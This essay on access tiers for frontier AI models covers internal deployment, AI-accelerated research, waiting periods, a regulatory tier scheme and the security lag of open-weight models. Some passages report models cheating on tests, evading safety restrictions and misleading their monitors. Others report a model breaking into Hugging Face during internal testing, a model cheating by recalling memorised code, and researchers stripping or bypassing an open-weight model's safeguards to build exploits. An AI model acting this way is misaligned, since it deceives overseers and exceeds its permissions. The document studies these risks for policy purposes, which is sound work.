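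Other programmes subsidise researchers' use of models without giving them deeper access. In a 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI offered safety researchers up to $1,000 in API credits and Anthropic offered $1,000 and sometimes more, with both companies' standard usage policies still applying. The institute found no such programme at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI, although all of these except xAI let researchers download the weights of frontier models. By contrast, Anthropic had given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access.

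The main difficulty of testing safeguards, which credits don't solve, is that a researcher looking for a jailbreak sends the same requests as a criminal. Anthropic's defence of Fable depends on noticing people who keep trying. A developer that closes the researcher's account may be following its rules correctly, but it ends the research and can discourage others from starting. The researcher may also lose access to the evidence that the weakness was real. A company could use the same rules to get rid of a critic, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary enforcement.

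Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a "safe harbour" for outside evaluation. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to take away their accounts. Researchers need both promises because they can't continue testing without an account, and even with one they may still fear being sued for publishing.

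If the developer decides who is acting in good faith, it can still exclude its critics, so an independent body such as a university could vet applicants or hear appeals. Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting evaluators with liability waivers and safe-harbour terms, and requiring them to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. Their paper covers evaluators who already have an agreement. A researcher without one would need the developer to promise these protections publicly before the research begins.

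## Models used only inside the company

A developer's own staff usually get a new model first, and sometimes nobody else ever gets it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned about this narrowest access tier. A company might hand its AI research to models that secretly pursued other goals, it said, or a few people might gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. The paper also acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used these models.

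Models can stay in this tier for months. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Another nine weeks passed before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often configure a model differently for their own staff, give it privileged access and use it for high-stakes work. The internal version may, for example, have fewer safeguards and be able to read the company's code or start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that shapes the developer's own research and infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research.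 A mistake in these tasks can affect more people than a mistake by a customer's coding agent, which might break a website. For example, if the developer's agent makes an error in the code that grades a new model's answers, the new model may learn the wrong behaviour and bring it to millions of users.

Internal use also produces no public complaints. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days, but if only OpenAI's researchers had used the model, one of them would have had to notice the problem and object.

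### How a withheld model helps build the next one

A company can still use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count a delayed release as slowing AI development.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models responsible included three unreleased ones, which METR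 called Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October.

Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The overall speed-up could still be much smaller, because a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day must still wait for it to run on the same chips. The estimates also came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and people may be poor judges of how long their work would have taken without the model.

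Humans still directed the work and mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

People who could test only the public models had much less complete evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could be explained differently, as one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer fit once METR included the unreleased models. An outside forecaster can therefore make a sensible estimate from public data and still be several months behind.

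METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI research.

Readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about helping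 others go faster is a plausible safety reason, but it supports the same secrecy as the commercial reason, so outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular redaction.

Google DeepMind's public accounts are harder to interpret. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, or the statements may be based on different measures. Outsiders can't tell which without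 Google's internal data.

### Models that staff consider unsafe to release

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

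The employees had two main concerns. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so the model can learn to cheat on them, including by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models also sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* notes that Axios did not name the employees, and outsiders can't examine the models to judge how common these problems are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI dismissed the concerns, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

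Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic rightly replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Limiting a model to employees prevents most misuse by outsiders, but it does nothing to stop the model itself from doing harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while the company was testing them internally. Thieves could also steal the weights of an unreleased model, perhaps before the company had built safeguards for it.

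Another option was to offer the models' abilities only through limited scientific, mathematical or business applications, according to BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI had already been more restrictive in mathematics.

### Publishing a model's results without the model

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

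Mathematics suits this kind of release because readers can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, as the Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anyone could run the code, but a mathematician still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original problem. Specialists had to read the arguments in the other 400 or so papers. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

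Outsiders could not run the model, so they could not test whether it would do as well on problems that OpenAI had not chosen. A correct proof also reveals almost nothing about safety. It can't show whether the model would break out of a test environment or cheat on a task that is harder to check.

As with Claude Security, publishing only results prevents attackers from asking the model for an exploit. But it is also much less useful than giving people access. A mathematician whose problem was not among the 4,000 gets nothing unless one of the published methods helps. This approach would also work badly in fields where checking an answer takes months of laboratory work, since a biologist who received 722 proposed drugs would have little idea which to try first.

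### Tests before staff get a model

Developers have traditionally done most of their testing before public release, by which time their own staff may have used the model for weeks. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview earlier, and its system card describes a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use an early version widely, the first time the company had done this. The review was meant to reduce the risk of the model damaging Anthropic's own systems. OpenAI later introduced alignment tests that could block wider internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

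A day is enough to run prepared tests and read some of the results, but it leaves little time to investigate anything strange. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed minimum period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, in which the company could use a new model only for safety testing. The minimum might have to increase as models improve, because some faults appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when one copy works for a long time or keeps memories between tasks.

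The proposal would let the company keep training the model during the wait. Otherwise, the company would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, an auditor could approve early use of one version, for example to stop another model that was already causing damage.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic had begun to delay some internal use of its models by the autumn. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes three broader measures, which news reports often confused. For instance, the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address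 security* (2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release.

| Measure | What Anthropic stops | What it can continue | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Work with those models inside the company | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Waiting period | Using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research | Safety, security and alignment work with that model, and capabilities research with older ones | 14 days per model |
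| Pretraining delay | Pretraining its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Anthropic paused releases because its classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. The pause gives the company a strong commercial reason to improve the classifiers, since it can't sell the new models widely until it does. It may also slow distillation, because competitors can't query an unreleased model. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. But while the pause lasts, the gap between the models Anthropic uses and those that outsiders can study will probably grow.

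The 14-day wait delays the use of a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and calls Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment. BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that safety researchers can start using a new model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. This should give them two weeks with a better tool than capabilities researchers have. However, the boundary between safety and capabilities work is unclear. If a safety team uses the new model to build a better test for cheating, the company can also use that test as a training signal and get a more capable model.

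The pretraining delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights from theft and improve the next model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted it and that the company might extend it. Anthropic was moving well over 100 people from other technical work to security, alignment and monitoring. It had also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

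### Why six weeks may delay danger by only days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It compared when these capabilities would arrive with and without the delay, using a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. Lifland adds that the model probably understates the effect slightly.

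The result is so small because research continues during the delay. Suppose, for simplicity, that the next model would make Anthropic's research 5% faster than the current one does. Getting it six weeks late would set research back by 5% of 42 days, or about two days. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods and could use them when pretraining began, so the delayed model might be better than one trained on time.

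A 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company applies it to every important new model, because the delays accumulate. Lifland estimates that using the wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

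All these numbers are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about a kind of progress that nobody has yet observed. They also don't measure what Amodei wanted the pretraining delay to achieve. If better security prevents the theft of one dangerous model, a six-week delay may be well worthwhile even if the next advance arrives almost on schedule. The estimate is a stronger objection to treating the delay as a way to slow AI progress. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial commercially, because a competitor can win customers in six weeks, but make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

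### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm when it had originally planned to start pretraining. Tech Trenches points out that the company chose both dates and will decide when its security is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

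There is some independent reason to believe the delay was real. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches, which is very critical of the company, believes Anthropic postponed something. It is unclear from the filing how much research slowed as a result.

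The 14-day wait is even harder to verify from outside, because someone would need to know when training ended and which research jobs used the model over the next two weeks. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to investigate, but Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't assign anyone to check or publish those records.

Under annawang's proposal, the company would send an auditor a hash of the model's weights, and the waiting period would start then. The auditor could later check the model in use against this hash without receiving the weights. The hash could prove that the company had registered a particular version, but not that nobody had used it early, so the auditor would still need usage records.

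### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and normally send summaries to the state every three months. Developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage these risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them.

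From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes one kind of report that would satisfy all three frameworks by describing the company's safeguards and the risks that remain.

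These rules are weaker than they may sound because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes, most obligations still begin when a company releases a system to others. Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends largely on whether a company has put a model on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a model the company never intends to sell. Amodei's proposed law would instead require a risk assessment each time a developer starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

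Timing is a problem even where the law clearly applies. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. By the time California received a summary covering July to September, Model 2 could already have helped build Models 3 and 4.

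## A proposal for tiers set by regulators, and the open-weight models outside any tier

In June 2026 US officials approved OpenAI's customers without published rules, and in most other cases the developer chose its own customers. Toh and Jain want public bodies to decide instead, using published criteria. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) sorts AI systems into three tiers, each with its own terms of access. These tiers work only while someone controls the model, and nobody controls the copies of an open-weight model. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the strongest closed models.

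### Three tiers and four axes

National AI safety institutes would assign the tiers, following criteria from an international standards body.

| | Tier 1: learning | Tier 2: exploration | Tier 3: full-scale frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Students, teachers, the public | Researchers, developers, businesses | Vetted organisations |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
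| Checks on users | None | Registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises | Full identity checks and logging |
| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Never public |

The institute would rate each system on four axes:

- Capability, judged by the computing power that went into training, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous skills. The tests for dangerous skills should count most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3.
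- Autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 the system only answers prompts, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
- Domain consequence, which is high in fields such as biological design, aviation and finance.
- Usage and safety, meaning what the developer offers the system for and how well its safeguards have held up in tests.

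A system gets the highest tier that any axis indicates:

T = max{T_C(C), T_A(A), T_D(D), T_S(S)}

C, A, D and S stand for the system's capability, autonomy, domain consequence, and usage and safety. T_C(C) is the tier (1, 2 or 3) the system would get based on capability alone, and T_A(A), T_D(D) and T_S(S) are the tiers for the other axes. T is the system's final tier. If the institute averaged these tiers instead, a small model that could design viruses might get a low tier because it had little autonomy.

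Another formula limits how widely a developer may offer the system:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously), and B is the widest access allowed. B must not grow as capability, autonomy or domain consequence rises. B reaches zero at C_max, the capability level above which nobody should build a system.

Toh and Jain also define B in terms of risk, as the largest X for which R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max. R is the expected harm, and R_max is the most harm the regulator will accept. K is the strength of the controls, such as logging and the power to cut users off. It falls as access (X) widens and rises with demonstrated safety (S). In effect, the regulator widens access until the expected harm reaches the limit. The paper gives no values for R or B, so the formulas show the direction of each effect but can't be used to decide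 a real case.

S also combines how dangerous a use is with how strong the evidence of safety is. A regulator would have to score these separately, because a more dangerous use should raise the tier, while better evidence of safety should widen access.

### One system, two tiers

A company might sell a bookkeeping assistant to small shops, then add a feature that lets it follow up on unpaid invoices and pay suppliers for weeks without asking for approval. The Tier 1 rating for level 1 is an assumption, because the paper doesn't say which tier the lower autonomy levels indicate.

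| Axis | Original version | Tier | With the new feature | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Well below the frontier | 2 | Unchanged | 2 |
| Autonomy | Level 1: one action at a time, after the user confirms | 1 | Level 3: long periods with authority to act | 3 |
| Domain consequence | Accounts of small shops | 1 | Unchanged | 1 |
| Usage and safety | Business automation, safeguards passed their tests | 2 | Offered for autonomous operation, same safeguards | 3 |
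| Result | | 2 | | 3 |

The extra autonomy also raises the usage rating, because the paper puts any system offered for autonomous operation in at least Tier 3. Shops could get the original version by registering, and the company might publish its weights. With the new feature, the company would have to vet every shop, log its use and keep the weights private.

Some extra caution makes sense, because an assistant that acts alone for weeks can empty a shop's account before anyone notices. But Tier 3 is meant for uses such as defence and critical infrastructure. A corner shop that wanted to automate its invoices would face the same kind of vetting as a company that wanted a model able to hack into banks.

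The company may have changed only the software around the model. If it had already published the weights, any customer could have built the same feature. A regulator would therefore have to rate an open-weight model by the most autonomy anyone could give it. Strong models now routinely work as agents, so few of them could stay in Tier 2 if their weights were open.

### Measurement, safeguards and enforcement

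Developers could assign tiers themselves, which is quick but leaves nobody to check them. Lawmakers could set thresholds, but these are slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, but their measurements may not be precise enough. For example, METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete differed more than twentyfold, depending on how METR counted cheating. A model may also remember test material from its training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training had contributed to the result.

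Such errors matter more when a system's overall tier is the highest it receives on any axis. Suppose a system belongs in Tier 1 on all four axes, and each rating has an independent 10% chance of being too high. The system would then have about a 34% chance of being placed in too high a tier.

Better safeguards can't lower a system's tier, because the tier still depends on the system's capability. They can only widen access up to the tier's limit. Claude Fable 5.2 would almost certainly be in Tier 3, so the public would lose access to it however good its classifiers became. Anthropic needed precise classifiers to sell Fable to everyone, and losing public access would remove much of the commercial reason for building them. If someone breaks a safeguard, the regulator can narrow access or provisionally move the system up a tier until the developer supplies new evidence. The paper includes no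 deadline for that decision and no way to contest it. Both were also missing when the US government forced Fable offline in June.

Toh and Jain argue that a small model gives learners most of what they need. That is plausible for a class on how language models work, but less so for a trainee nurse who asks about drug doses, because a weaker model makes more mistakes and a beginner is less likely to notice them. Advanced learners could use Tier 2, but they might have to register. A fixed limit for Tier 1 would also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

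Safety researchers would fare better in principle, since the proposal requires access for auditors and red-teamers in both Tier 2 and Tier 3. But it doesn't specify who qualifies or how much of the model they may see, and the disputes over evaluators' access at OpenAI were largely about such details.

One country could enforce the tiers on its own developers and on companies that host models there, but not on a foreign developer that publishes weights. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In July the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models.

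Strict domestic tiers could also push users toward foreign models. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that unpredictable US decisions about access to Fable and Sol were encouraging people to adopt Chinese open-weight models, though low prices also contributed. Toh and Jain accept that some weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs. They expect their scheme to make both rarer and more expensive, and say it needs regulators to cooperate across borders.

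### The case for open weights

For many users, open weights are insurance against decisions they don't control. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain why their security company, Hacktron, tests such models. A government can put a closed model under export controls, or the model's developer can secretly add limits that make it worse at security work. Anthropic's customers experienced both within days of Fable's launch in June. Hacktron minds hidden limits more, because customers who are blocked outright at least know to use something else.

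AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a provider can't alter or retire a model that the user holds. A hospital could test one version thoroughly and keep using it for years. Open weights also allow some safety research that a hosted model doesn't, including work by AISI's own staff.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI calculated the cost of hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which covers a report by Mozilla, notes that companies running their own models are also responsible for security, updates and legal compliance. Mozilla supports open models, but it found that 73% of large companies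 used closed models and 57% used open ones.

The largest open-weight models are still hard to run because of the hardware they need. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI processors. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent it from a hosting company. They can switch hosts more easily than they could replace a closed model, but they lose some of the privacy and independence that made open weights attractive.

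### What a developer can no longer do

When researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could retrain the classifier for everyone. A developer that has published a model's weights can't repair or monitor existing copies, ban a user or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the trained refusals. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal work.

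Removing the refusals may not be necessary. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, but independent tests of GLM-5.2 had similar results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, though it judged the model's record on safeguards and security to be mixed overall.

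Hosting companies could restore some control, since they can monitor customers much as a closed developer does, but so far they seem to do little. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used hosted copies of GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser and triggered no safeguard at any provider. They had described the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker could. A national regulator could require hosts to check for such use, which would be easier to enforce than a rule against downloading, though criminals with enough hardware could still run the model themselves.

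### How far behind open weights are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores, using general benchmark results from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

A short lag can mean a large gap in ability when the frontier moves quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months as the US tightens controls on AI chips and American developers make distillation harder.

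*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models' hacking ability using Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index in October, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. It is unclear whether those months are counted back from October or from GLM-5.3's release in August. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the result as today's best open model matching the top closed models of 6–7 months ago. If the months are counted back from October, those closed models date from March or April, and GLM-5.3 reached their level after only four or five months.

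Other tests also suggest that the cyber lag may be shorter than six months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as a model released four months earlier, while its overall ability was similar to that of a model released six months earlier. Open-weight models are therefore not always further behind in hacking than in other work.

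### How long a restriction holds

Suppose a developer restricts a model on 7 April, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and open-weight models match it 6.5 months later, the middle of Epoch AI's range for this lag. Restriction alone would keep the model's capabilities from most attackers until about 22 October. Other lags give very different dates.

| Assumed lag | Basis | Restriction holds until |
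|---|---|---|
| 93 days | Raschka's overall figure | 9 July 2026 |
| 4 months | AISI's short hacking tasks | 7 August 2026 |
| 6.5 months | Epoch AI's cyber index | About 22 October 2026 |
| 9 months | The possible future lag that Tom's Hardware reports | 7 January 2027 |

On one important skill, the restriction was effective for less time than Epoch AI's figure suggests. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The gap may be wider on other tasks, but an attacker who wants exploits doesn't need a model that matches Mythos Preview on everything. GPT-2's restriction lasted about six months before two students published a copy.

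Defenders can use only part of this time to look for flaws, because they also have to repair what they find. Serious flaws found by Glasswing's open-source scans took two weeks to patch on average. If confirming and reporting a flaw took another four weeks and users needed eight weeks to install the patch, the whole process would take 14 weeks. With a 6.5-month lag, only flaws found by mid-July would be fixed in time. With a four-month lag, defenders would have to find them by about 1 May, little more than three weeks after getting the model.

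The four-week and eight-week figures are invented, and for many flaws they are too optimistic. On 2 November, eleven days after the calculated date, nearly nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

The calculation also makes several assumptions about developers and attackers:

- Open-weight developers match the restricted skill as quickly as they matched earlier ones. AISI warned in July that its measured lag couldn't predict whether they would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.
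- Nobody steals the restricted model, and no other company sells the same skill without good safeguards.
- Attackers can get enough computing power to use the open-weight model as soon as it appears.
- Defenders begin work on the first day, and attackers don't find the same flaws by other means.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that the progress of open-weight models had settled the question of whether to restrict such skills. That goes too far, because a four-month head start is valuable to a company like Mozilla, which can repair its own browser within weeks. It does much less for software that depends on a few volunteers. A developer can also renew the head start by restricting its next model, but defenders would begin the new period with a backlog of repairs from the last one.

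Capable open-weight models also let attackers exploit the patch gap cheaply. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to build attacks from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The team spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. Each successful attack took less than two days to build, while both browsers ship updates weekly. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to send them to users.
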